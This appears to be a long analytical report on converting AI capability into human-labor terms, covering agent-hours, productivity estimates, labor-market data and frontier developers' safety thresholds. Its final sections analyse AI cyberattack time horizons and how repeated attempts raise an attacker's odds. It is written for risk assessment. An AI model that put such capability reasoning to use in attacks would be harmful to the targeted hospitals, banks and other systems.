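The 880,000 hours are an upper limit on running time, because some agents may have started late, stopped early or waited for others. The conversion to person-years depends on the length of a human working year. A machine can run for 8,760 hours a year, so 880,000 hours are only about 100 years of continuous running.

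The 440 person-years measure machine effort. Converting them into the human work that the proof replaced requires knowing how much an agent gets done in an hour compared with a mathematician, which nobody has measured. The run would equal 4,400 person-years if each agent worked ten times as fast as a mathematician, but only 44 if agents worked at human speed and nine in ten just repeated what others had done.

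There may be no correct number of person-years. Ten thousand mathematicians working for 88 hours each, a little over two weeks, would also put in 440 person-years, and nobody would expect them to produce the proof. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without solving it, so there is no recorded human solution time to compare with.

The count also leaves out the human work the agents started from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if OpenAI is right, the agents had decades of published mathematics to build on.

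OpenAI's agent-workdays, which count eight hours of running time as a day whatever the agent achieves, have caused similar confusion. Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* reported August's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* avoided this mistake. By October, according to The Rundown AI, running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours, or about two agents running around the clock for each researcher.

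### Many copies or faster ones

The formula for counting workers multiplies copies by speed, as if twice as many agents were always as good as agents twice as fast. That is true only of parallel labor. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours consist of steps that must follow one another. With n agents, each v times as fast as a person, it takes

hours = (100 + 900 / n) / v

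| Agents | Speed | Worker count | Hours to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | same as a person | 100 | 109 |
| 10,000 | same as a person | 10,000 | 100.1 |
| 1 | 10 times a person | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 times a person | 1,000 | 10.9 |

A single fast agent, which counts as 10 workers, finishes at the same time as 10,000 agents at human speed. A forecast is therefore more useful if it gives the number of copies and their speed separately. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does this, predicting about a million copies thinking 50 times as fast as people, on 6% of a leading company's computing power. A reader who sees only "50 million workers" can't tell how long a project with 100 hours of serial work would take. It would take at least two hours at 50 times human speed and at least 100 hours at human speed.

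The formula for the project also assumes that agents spend no time coordinating. If each of 10,000 agents read one message from every other agent, at ten seconds per message, the reading would take each agent almost 28 hours, about a third of the Navier–Stokes run. A company can avoid most of this reading by having agents report to a few coordinators, but then an agent may never learn that another has already ruled out its idea.

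AI agents that do research also use chips that their experiments need. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experiments limit a company's progress, it should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human researcher's. That goes too far if running the copies takes only 6% of the computing power, because choosing even slightly better experiments could make up for the experiments lost. The argument works better as an objection to the headcount itself, because ten thousand extra researchers, human or AI, would mostly be waiting to run experiments if the company had no extra chips for them.

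### Copies that fail together

Ten thousand human experts would bring different training and habits to a problem, but copies of one model share blind spots, so when one makes an error, many others are likely to make it too.

METR's repeated runs give some idea of how alike copies are. 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% would be unanimous if the runs were independent, with a chance of success that depends on the AI and the length of the task.

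Part of this gap comes from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, so the 83% does not directly measure shared blind spots. But another attempt usually has the same result as the last one, and that matters more than the cause to someone deciding how many copies to run.

Suppose an AI succeeds in half its attempts. If the attempts were independent and every task equally hard, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten copies solves any given task. If instead the AI always solves 40% of tasks, never solves another 40%, and has an even chance on each of the rest, using ten copies raises the share of tasks solved from 50% to about 60%.

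Very large numbers of copies can still help, because a few failed attempts don't show that a task is impossible. An AI with a 1% chance of success will fail six times in a row 94% of the time, but 500 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. Someone then has to find it among the 500 results. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this approach because a program can check a formal proof, whereas finding the one good business plan among 500 could take longer than writing a good one.

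Copies add even less when people use them to give opinions, for example on whether a paper is sound. If the errors of n reviewers have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their judgments is as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of only 0.1, which is an assumed value, 10,000 copies are worth about ten independent reviewers. Human experts make correlated errors too, so a fair comparison would require the same figure for people.

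METR (2026) describes a related limit in a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Even if an agent can improve the training program more than a person can for $1,000, running the agent twice would not double the improvement. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so the second run has fewer left to find, while people can go on to other kinds.

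### What a headcount leaves out

Counting AI systems as workers can also make AI look less useful than it is. A company needs months or years to recruit and train 10,000 more employees, but it can start 10,000 copies of an agent as soon as it has the chips and stop them when the work is done. This matters most for work that comes in bursts, such as repairing a fault that affects thousands of programs at once.

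Copies of an AI system don't resign. Suppose 20 of every 100 employees leave a company each year. If each replacement needs a month to become useful, the company loses less than 2% of its labor. If replacements work at half speed for two years, it loses about 20%. The lack of turnover therefore matters much more in jobs that take years to learn.

Epoch AI adds that if millions of agents could learn from their work and share the results, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. This is a big assumption, because copies have in common only what the model learned in training unless someone builds a way to record later lessons and other agents make good use of the record.

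Counting in workers understates AI capability most when AI can do something that no number of ordinary workers could do. A thousand people who can't follow a proof can't do the work of one mathematician, so a count in average workers gives no sensible value for the Navier–Stokes result. Epoch AI expects its method to give a lower bound on AI's economic impact once AI can take over many more human tasks, because AI will then also do things that no person could.

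### Agent bills and wages

Companies can compare agents and people by cost, as OpenAI does in its November report. The Rundown AI reports that in October the median researcher's daily agent use was worth $2,400 at API list prices, the rates outside customers pay. In mid-August it was a little over $600. Those two doublings in about two months are consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

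METR values the labor of NanoGPT contributors at $150 an hour. At that rate an eight-hour day costs $1,200, so the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use has a list price equal to two days' pay. OpenAI's researchers probably cost more than $150 an hour, which would lower the ratio of agent spending to pay. The list price probably also exceeds what it costs OpenAI to run the agents, although chips that serve its researchers can't serve customers at the same time. Because the ratio compares two expenses, if OpenAI doubled its prices, the same work by agents would appear to be worth four days' pay.

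A survey reported by The Rundown AI comes closer to measuring what the agents are worth to their users. The median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If the team lost those people for the same three months, six people with agents would be as productive as ten without, or about 1.7 times as productive per person. The agents would then add the work of about two-thirds of a person for each remaining researcher, compared with the 5.7 agent-workdays in the running-time figures. Because the question was hypothetical, the answer is only a rough guide.

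A second amount is what a person would have cost. In Epoch AI's comparison, an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, and GPT-5 does the same task for $1 to $10. The engineer therefore costs 5 to 100 times as much as the agent, but only on tasks the agent completes, and only if nobody checks the result. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and an engineer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt. Each success then costs $27 to $70, mostly for the engineer's time, and an engineer doing the task alone would cost less than twice as much.

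The agent's cost in this comparison also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A 13-fold price cut would bring GPT-5's cost of $1 to $10 below a dollar but leave the engineer's 15 minutes unchanged.

Pricing an agent's work at human wages also assigns full value to "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would have paid a person to do. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository and had language models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors finished work estimated at more than 24 hours on 8% of the days studied, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved. At $150 an hour, the same method would price the Navier–Stokes run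 at $132 million, although the prize for the problem is $1 million.

A result can be worth much more or much less than it costs to produce, whether an agent or a person does the work. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor, to make NanoGPT training 1% faster. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $1,000. If someone would otherwise have paid a person to find it, the agent has saved them $1,500. But for a company that spends $10,000 on training, a 1% saving is worth $100, so the company has lost $900. If the same improvement worked on a $100 million training run, it would be worth $1 million.

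METR's proposed measure, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget, so the measure avoids assigning one price to its labor. In METR's tests, published in July 2026, the horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had horizons in the thousands of dollars. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup was inefficient, so comparing model prices with wages would have left out most of the cost.

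The dollar figures predate stronger models and describe agents working without human guidance. The expenditure horizon also has no finite value if an agent is more cost-effective than people at every budget, because the two curves then never cross.

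## Estimating economic impact from human hours

Economists turn hours saved on particular tasks into a gain for the whole economy with one multiplication:

productivity gain = share of work affected × time saved on it × labor's share of costs

If AI affects 10% of all work and saves 20% of the time that work takes, and labor makes up 60% of costs, total factor productivity rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 1.2%. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small saving in one part of an economy raises total productivity by the saving times that part's share of the economy.

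This is a one-time gain. Spread over ten years, a gain of 1.2% adds only about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth.

### The same formula gives 0.7% and 20%

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of work, and assumes that automating 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work, would be profitable within ten years. If automation cuts labor costs on those tasks by 27%, and labor makes up a little over half of total costs, productivity rises by about 0.7% over ten years.

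*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's 19.9% but includes work that would not be profitable to automate, and replaces his 27% with a productivity boost of 175.1%. Multiplying 19.9% by 175.1% and by a labor share of 57% gives a gain of 20%, about 28 times Acemoglu's. Including the unprofitable work raises the estimate by a factor of 4.3, and the larger boost raises it by a factor of 6.5.

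That 20% is too high even with the paper's own inputs, because the calculation uses a productivity boost as if it were a time saving. Someone who gets 175% more done per hour needs 64% less time for each task. With 64% in the formula, the gain is about 7%.

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, from November 2025, contains the most quoted high estimate. Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations with users and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The average estimated time saving was about 80%. Anthropic weighted the savings by occupation and wages, assumed that the whole US economy would adopt AI of the same capability within ten years, and calculated that labor productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year, which corresponds to about 1.1 points a year of total factor productivity growth.

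Anthropic uses logarithms, which suit large savings better. If a task takes a fifth of the time, people can do five times as much of it, so an 80% saving counts as ln 5, or 1.61. Working backward from the 1.8 points gives an affected share of about 11% of work.

| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | about 11% | 2.4 |
| Saving on that work | 0.27 | 1.61 | 6 |
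| Labor's share of costs | just over half | about 60% | 1.1 |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.7% | about 11% | 16 |

The time saved matters most. If Anthropic had used Acemoglu's 27%, its estimate would have fallen from 1.8 points a year to about 0.35.

There are good reasons to doubt the 80% estimate. The conversations don't show how long people spend checking and fixing Claude's work afterward. Anthropic notes that controlled trials have usually found smaller savings (56%, 40%, 26% and 14%) and sometimes a loss. It also tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Claude's estimates correlated with the actual times nearly as well as the developers' own did (0.44 versus 0.50), but Claude overestimated how long short tasks take. This inflates the estimated savings on short tasks, which are common in chats.

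The estimated share of work affected is also easy to change. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the calculation with a million conversations. It counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, a cutoff chosen because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. When tasks that appeared as few as 15 times were included, the estimate rose to about 5 points a year. It rose because the larger sample caught more rare tasks, not because Claude had become more useful. The method treats 15 conversations about a task as evidence that AI could speed up that task everywhere.

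Appel and colleagues also corrected for failures by multiplying each task's saving by Claude's success rate on it. This lowered the estimate to 1.2 points a year for conversations in the Claude app and 1.0 for use through other companies' software.

The correction may still be too small, because it assumes that a failed attempt wastes no time. Suppose Claude cuts a one-hour task to 12 minutes but fails a third of the time, and the user then does the whole task by hand. The average time is 32 minutes, a saving of 47%. If every task were like this, the estimate of 1.8 points would fall to about 0.7. Appel and colleagues' correction is right if people use Claude only for the parts of a task that it does well.

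### When the slowest task limits the whole

Tasks are often complements, meaning that people need the results of all of them together. The usefulness of a gain on one task then depends on the others, but adding up savings task by task assumes it doesn't.

A home inspector, for example, might spend 4 hours visiting each house and 4 hours writing the report. If AI cuts the writing time by 80%, to 48 minutes, an inspection takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, and the inspector can complete 1.67 times as many. Even if reports took no time, the inspector could only complete twice as many. The logarithmic formula gives 2.24 times as many for the 80% cut, and its estimate keeps growing without limit as the writing gets faster.

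If one person does the visits and another writes the reports, the firm completes no more inspections than before. The writer is idle for most of the day until the firm hires more inspectors or cuts the writer's hours.

| How the two tasks combine | Output after AI cuts writing by 80% |
|---|---|
| Two people who can't do each other's work | 1 times |
| One person who must do both for every house | 1.67 times |
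| Logarithmic formula | 2.24 times |
| One person who can sell reports alone, at the same value per original hour | 5 times |

Appel and colleagues varied the elasticity of substitution between the tasks in each occupation. At an elasticity of 0.5, where their formula gives the same result as Amdahl's law, the estimate falls from 1.8 points a year to 0.7–0.9, or to 0.6–0.8 after also correcting for failures. At an elasticity of 1.5, where workers can move toward the tasks AI speeds up most, the estimate rises to 2.2–2.6 before correcting for failures.

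Even the low figures account only for bottlenecks within occupations. If builders can't start work until an inspector has visited, faster architects won't lead to more houses, and the calculation leaves this out.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2% a year. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) attributes this to computers doing some steps very fast while people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

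### Why hour-long horizons did not automate hour-long tasks

In 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why people were still writing their own email. Most emails take a person much less than an hour to write, and the models could write a decent one in seconds.

Part of the answer is that METR measured the horizon on software tasks and at 50% reliability. The most important part for economic estimates is that writing is a small piece of answering an email. Someone who replies to a job offer has to know whether they want the job and when they are free to talk. A follow-up on a project depends on what people said in a meeting that nobody recorded. Epoch AI thinks some of this context is easy to give an AI, such as access to a calendar. Recording everyday conversations would be much harder, because it raises privacy and security problems and people would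 have to accept being recorded.

Suppose an email takes six minutes to write without AI. If it takes four minutes to explain the situation to an AI and read its draft, the AI saves two minutes, even if every draft is perfect. A benchmark that supplies the context in the instructions would record the full six minutes as work the AI can do.

In an extreme case described by Epoch AI, being able to do every one-second task would not be enough for an AI to run the economy, even though any job can in principle be cut into one-second steps. Each step depends on what happened in the others, and someone has to keep track of that and work out which step caused a bad result. Adding up the lengths of a job's tasks therefore doesn't measure the whole job unless the total also includes this work.

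Which tasks AI can do matters more than how many. Appel and colleagues found that Claude was used for only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers, but one of those, reading and entering data, takes up most of their day. For microbiologists, Claude covered half the tasks but not the laboratory work that takes the most time. An estimate that counts tasks equally would wrongly show AI affecting microbiologists more than data entry workers.

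### Adoption, liability and reorganization

Anthropic assumes that adoption takes ten years. If it took 30, the estimated gain would fall from 1.8 points a year to 0.6, with the same AI and the same savings.

AI has spread quickly by some measures. Appel and colleagues estimate that Claude use per person could be equal across US states within two to five years, whereas important 20th-century technologies took about half a century to spread across the country. But their estimate is based on a change over three months, and use could be equal across states but very low in all of them.

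Companies can also adopt AI without relying on it much. IP Carrier's *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026) describes a survey of firms in four countries. About 70% of the firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

Those figures give a rough check on the time savings. If AI cuts the time for a task by 80%, then 1.5 hours of work with AI replaces 7.5 hours without it, saving six hours a week. If it cuts the time by 27%, the same 1.5 hours of work with AI saves 33 minutes, or 1.4% of a 40-hour week. Most firms would surely notice the larger saving but not the smaller one. The survey fits the smaller saving much better, although executives may use AI differently from their staff.

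Liability slows adoption further. A doctor or structural engineer who is legally responsible for a result has to check it, however often the AI is right. A regulator may also have to approve the new procedure before anyone can use it.

Reorganization can take the longest and may also bring the largest gains. Anthropic points out that electricity, computers and the internet raised productivity most when firms reorganized production around them. A software company whose engineers write code five times as fast may still release new features only once a month until it changes how it reviews and approves them.

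### What makes the estimates too low

People buy more when prices fall. Suppose clients pay $1,000 each for 100 contract reviews a year, and AI cuts the price to $200. The simple formula counts a saving of $800 on each of the 100 reviews, or $80,000. But if total spending stays at $100,000 as the price falls, clients will buy 500 reviews, and the 400 extra ones add to the gain because they are worth more to clients than the $200 each costs. The total gain is then $100,000 × ln 5, or about $161,000, roughly twice the simple estimate.

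Anthropic's logarithmic formula already includes this gain if total spending on the task stays the same. It understates the gain if demand grows enough to raise total spending, and overstates it if demand hardly grows.

The example also shows why hours saved are a poor guide to jobs. With an 80% time saving, each review takes a fifth of the hours, so total hours stay the same if clients buy five times as many reviews but fall by 60% if they buy only twice as many.

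Many uses of AI replace no paid work. For example, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer may ask an AI about a lease. No one loses wages, so a calculation based on today's wage bill gives the help no value. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the value of generative AI to US consumers, beyond what they pay for it, at $172 billion a year by early 2026. That is roughly half a percent of US GDP, and little of it appears in productivity statistics because people get much of it free.

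Counting hours saved also misses better results. If an AI takes as long as an engineer to design a furnace, but its design burns 5% less fuel, the factory saves fuel every year even though the AI saved no design time. Anthropic's estimate also excludes new products and scientific discoveries, which may be the largest omission. Saving time on existing work raises productivity once, but faster research could raise it again every year.

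### Jobs, wages and productivity in 2026

Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports official data showing that US labor productivity grew at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. That happens to match the sum of Anthropic's estimate and the 1.8% annual growth it gives for the period since 2019, but a single quarter is a poor test. Year-over-year growth had not sped up. It was 2.1% in the third quarter, compared with 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

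Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Imas argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that revised data were showing signs of gains from AI. That may be right, but the average since 2019 includes three years before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain all of the improvement.

The data are better for testing high estimates than low ones. If AI had added 1.8 points to the 1.5% pace of 2007 to 2019, productivity would be growing at 3.3% a year, well above the actual 2.1%. The gap doesn't refute Anthropic's figure, because adoption could come late in the ten years. Acemoglu's estimate is about 0.07 points a year, which is too small to detect. The Bureau's revision to the second quarter, from 1.4% to 2.1% annualized, was ten times as large.

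Employment data show a clearer effect, but only for young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no such gap. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines were largest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

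The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the gap began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They treat the results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) did not find the same problem in unemployment. The unemployment rate for recent US graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with the rate for older graduates. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking did not change the result. Both studies could be right, since a graduate who would have become a junior programmer may have found work in a less exposed occupation.

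The French evidence resembles the US payroll data. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

Researchers disagree about AI's effect on wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted the number of workers, not their base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, finds that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no effect on employment. But the drop was largest among service workers, at 24.3%, and top earners had no significant drop. AI use is heaviest in well-paid office work, so another cause seems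 likely, such as the end of the labor shortages that had raised low wages after the pandemic.

None of these series moves like the task-level measures. METR's latest time horizons grow about tenfold a year, while productivity growth is close to its average since 2019. The employment gap for young workers is at least moving in the expected direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that it has widened steadily since they first measured it in August 2025.

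### Slow diffusion or explosive growth

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have large effects, as electricity did, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them, which happen at different speeds. A laboratory can double a model's time horizon in a few months without speeding up how hospitals redesign their procedures or how courts settle who is liable. In safety-critical fields, they expect use to lag behind capability by decades.

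The view in "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't depend on AI being weak. According to a guide on the Normal Tech site, readers who came round to this view after the disappointing release of GPT-5 may have misunderstood it. A better model is therefore not a strong argument against the view unless people also put that model to use faster.

The case for explosive growth assumes that machines can replace people in every task, including building more machines. An economy can't quickly produce more adult workers, however rich it gets, but it can build more chips and robots. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000 and produces $50,000 a year after running costs. If its owners spend all of that on more machines, the number of machine workers grows by 50% a year. Some of them can also do research that makes the next machines cheaper, so growth may speed up. Slow adoption by existing firms might not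 prevent this, because new firms could start without human staff.

Economists who emphasize weak links accept much of this argument. Jones thinks growth could accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this process with historical data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They find that on individual tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

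Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that the paper suggests output will be 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30%.

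Much of the disagreement is about how much essential work only people can do, and how long that will remain true. If everyone moves into that work and machines do the rest without using any human time, Amdahl's law limits how far output can rise. The last column shows average growth if the economy took 15 years to reach that limit.

| Work that only people can do | Highest possible output | Average growth over 15 years |
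|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times today's | 5% a year |
| 20% | 5 times | 11% a year |
| 5% | 20 times | 22% a year |
| 1% | 100 times | 36% a year |

Weak links therefore don't rule out a period of explosive growth. If people were essential for only 5% of work, growth could still exceed that of any large economy in history before the economy reached its limit. The calculation ignores shortages of energy, materials and land, which could slow growth well before then. But if people remain essential for half of all work, even perfect AI for the other half would only double output.

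Today's modest productivity growth can't settle the argument, because both sides expect it while people still do many essential tasks. An industry where AI already succeeds at every task, including coordination and final checks, would be a better test. If firms there still take ten years to change how they work, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion. If firms with almost no staff take over the market within two or three years, adoption slows AI's economic impact much less than they think.

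For the whole economy, the best test combines productivity growth with labor's share of output. When people remain the bottleneck, their work becomes more valuable. Appel and colleagues cite Gans and Goldfarb's argument that partial automation can therefore raise labor income. Full substitution should push labor's share down while growth accelerates. In the third quarter of 2026, labor's share of US business output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Without faster growth, that could just mean owners are keeping more of the income. If the share kept falling while productivity grew by more than 5% a year for several years, it would be very hard to defend the view that AI is spreading slowly through the economy.

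## Judging risk from human hours

Slow adoption limits AI's effect on the economy but gives little protection against misuse, because one attacker can use a new ability as soon as it is available. AI developers therefore try to decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Some thresholds express the AI's ability as an amount of human labor.

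### Three thresholds for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all set thresholds for AI that does AI research, since faster research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner.

| Developer | AI does researchers' work | AI speeds up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost | "double the rate of progress" |
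| OpenAI, High level | like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | none |
| OpenAI, Critical level | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | a new generation of models in "1/5th the wall-clock time" it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at about the same cost | progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

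Suppose an AI could do all of a company's research at three times what the researchers cost. It would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's. Google's wording is also ambiguous, because "any team" could mean at least one team or every team.

The speed thresholds differ even more. Anthropic compares its current pace with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. OpenAI compares its pace with 2024, and Google gives no number. A company whose progress had roughly doubled, as METR estimates Anthropic's has, would be at Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's.

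Doubling the rate of AI progress differs from doubling the work researchers get done. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. According to its version history, Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April because readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubled productivity. By Greenblatt's rough formula, doubled productivity would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

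OpenAI calls its fivefold speedup a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it met the condition. Anthropic can act sooner because its definition includes a doubling that it expects but hasn't observed, and it did so in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the filing is about where the company's research is heading and the documentation is about a single model. But outsiders can't easily check a threshold that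 depends on a company's expectations.

Thresholds based on job titles are no easier to check. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines its "superhuman research-scientist". The post adds that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. The objection about definitions also applies to the "mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI's agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided in October, but the framework gives no success rate for deciding whether that counts as a highly performant assistant.

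Stating the threshold in hours would be clearer. Anthropic's first policy did something like this, with a benchmark of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". The best models' 50% horizons on software tasks have since passed that range, but the models have not replaced Anthropic's researchers. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it now needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out a model having crossed its research threshold.

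The thresholds for weapons depend on how rare a skill is, not how long the work takes. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is based on whether AI could replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A total in human hours counts an ordinary graduate's hour the same as a rare specialist's, even though thousands of hours of the graduate's work would not meet the threshold and far fewer of the specialist's might.

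### Time horizons for cyberattacks

Researchers have applied METR's method to cybersecurity, where many tasks are self-contained and a program can check whether a break-in worked. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models find and exploit weaknesses in isolated test systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI calculates horizons at 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

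In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

AISI couldn't tell how much better, because only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and always completed the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI uses the limit to compare models over time, but an attacker can use more tokens. On its larger simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit, and found that results would probably keep improving with more.

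Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a separate study with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and says the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If METR's average slope also holds for cyber tasks, three hours at 50% success corresponds to about 36 minutes at 80%, which fits well with AISI's results. AISI's figure for Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released about four months before Opus 4.6, was 16 minutes, and at a doubling every 4.7 months it would have grown to about 30 minutes by the time Opus 4.6 came out.

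METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours. Anyone who used that figure to judge cyber risk would have started from a number four times as high as Lyptus's.

### One success in many attempts

An employer wants an AI to succeed at most of its tasks, so a 50% or 80% horizon is a natural thing to measure. An attacker may need only one success and be willing to fail many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

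1 − (1 − p)^n

At 2% per attempt, 200 attempts succeed at least once with 98% probability.

The horizon at 2% success would therefore matter more to this attacker than the horizon at 50%, but nobody has measured it. If the 50% horizon is 27 hours and success follows a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, success falls to 2% at about 2,400 hours, more than a person-year. If the failure rate is constant instead, success falls to 2% at about 150 hours. An attacker who keeps retrying could therefore complete a task between 6 and 90 times as long as the 50% horizon, depending on which curve is right in a range where there is no data.

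Repeated attempts are rarely independent, as METR's results suggest. In most of its sets of runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. The table shows different ways an average success rate of 2% can arise and what each implies for someone who makes 200 attempts.

| What produces the 2% average | All 200 attempts on one random target | One attempt on each of 200 random targets |
|---|---|---|
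| Every target falls to 2% of attempts | 98% | 98% |
| One target in ten falls to 20% of attempts, the rest never fall | 10% | 98% |
| One target in fifty always falls, the rest never fall | 2% | 98% |

Correlation between attempts protects a particular hospital or bank from an attacker who keeps trying, but it does little to protect hospitals or banks in general from an attacker who doesn't care which one they breach. The last column assumes that the targets are independent. The chance would be lower if they all ran the same software, so that an attack would work on all of them or none.

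### Short tasks and fast attackers

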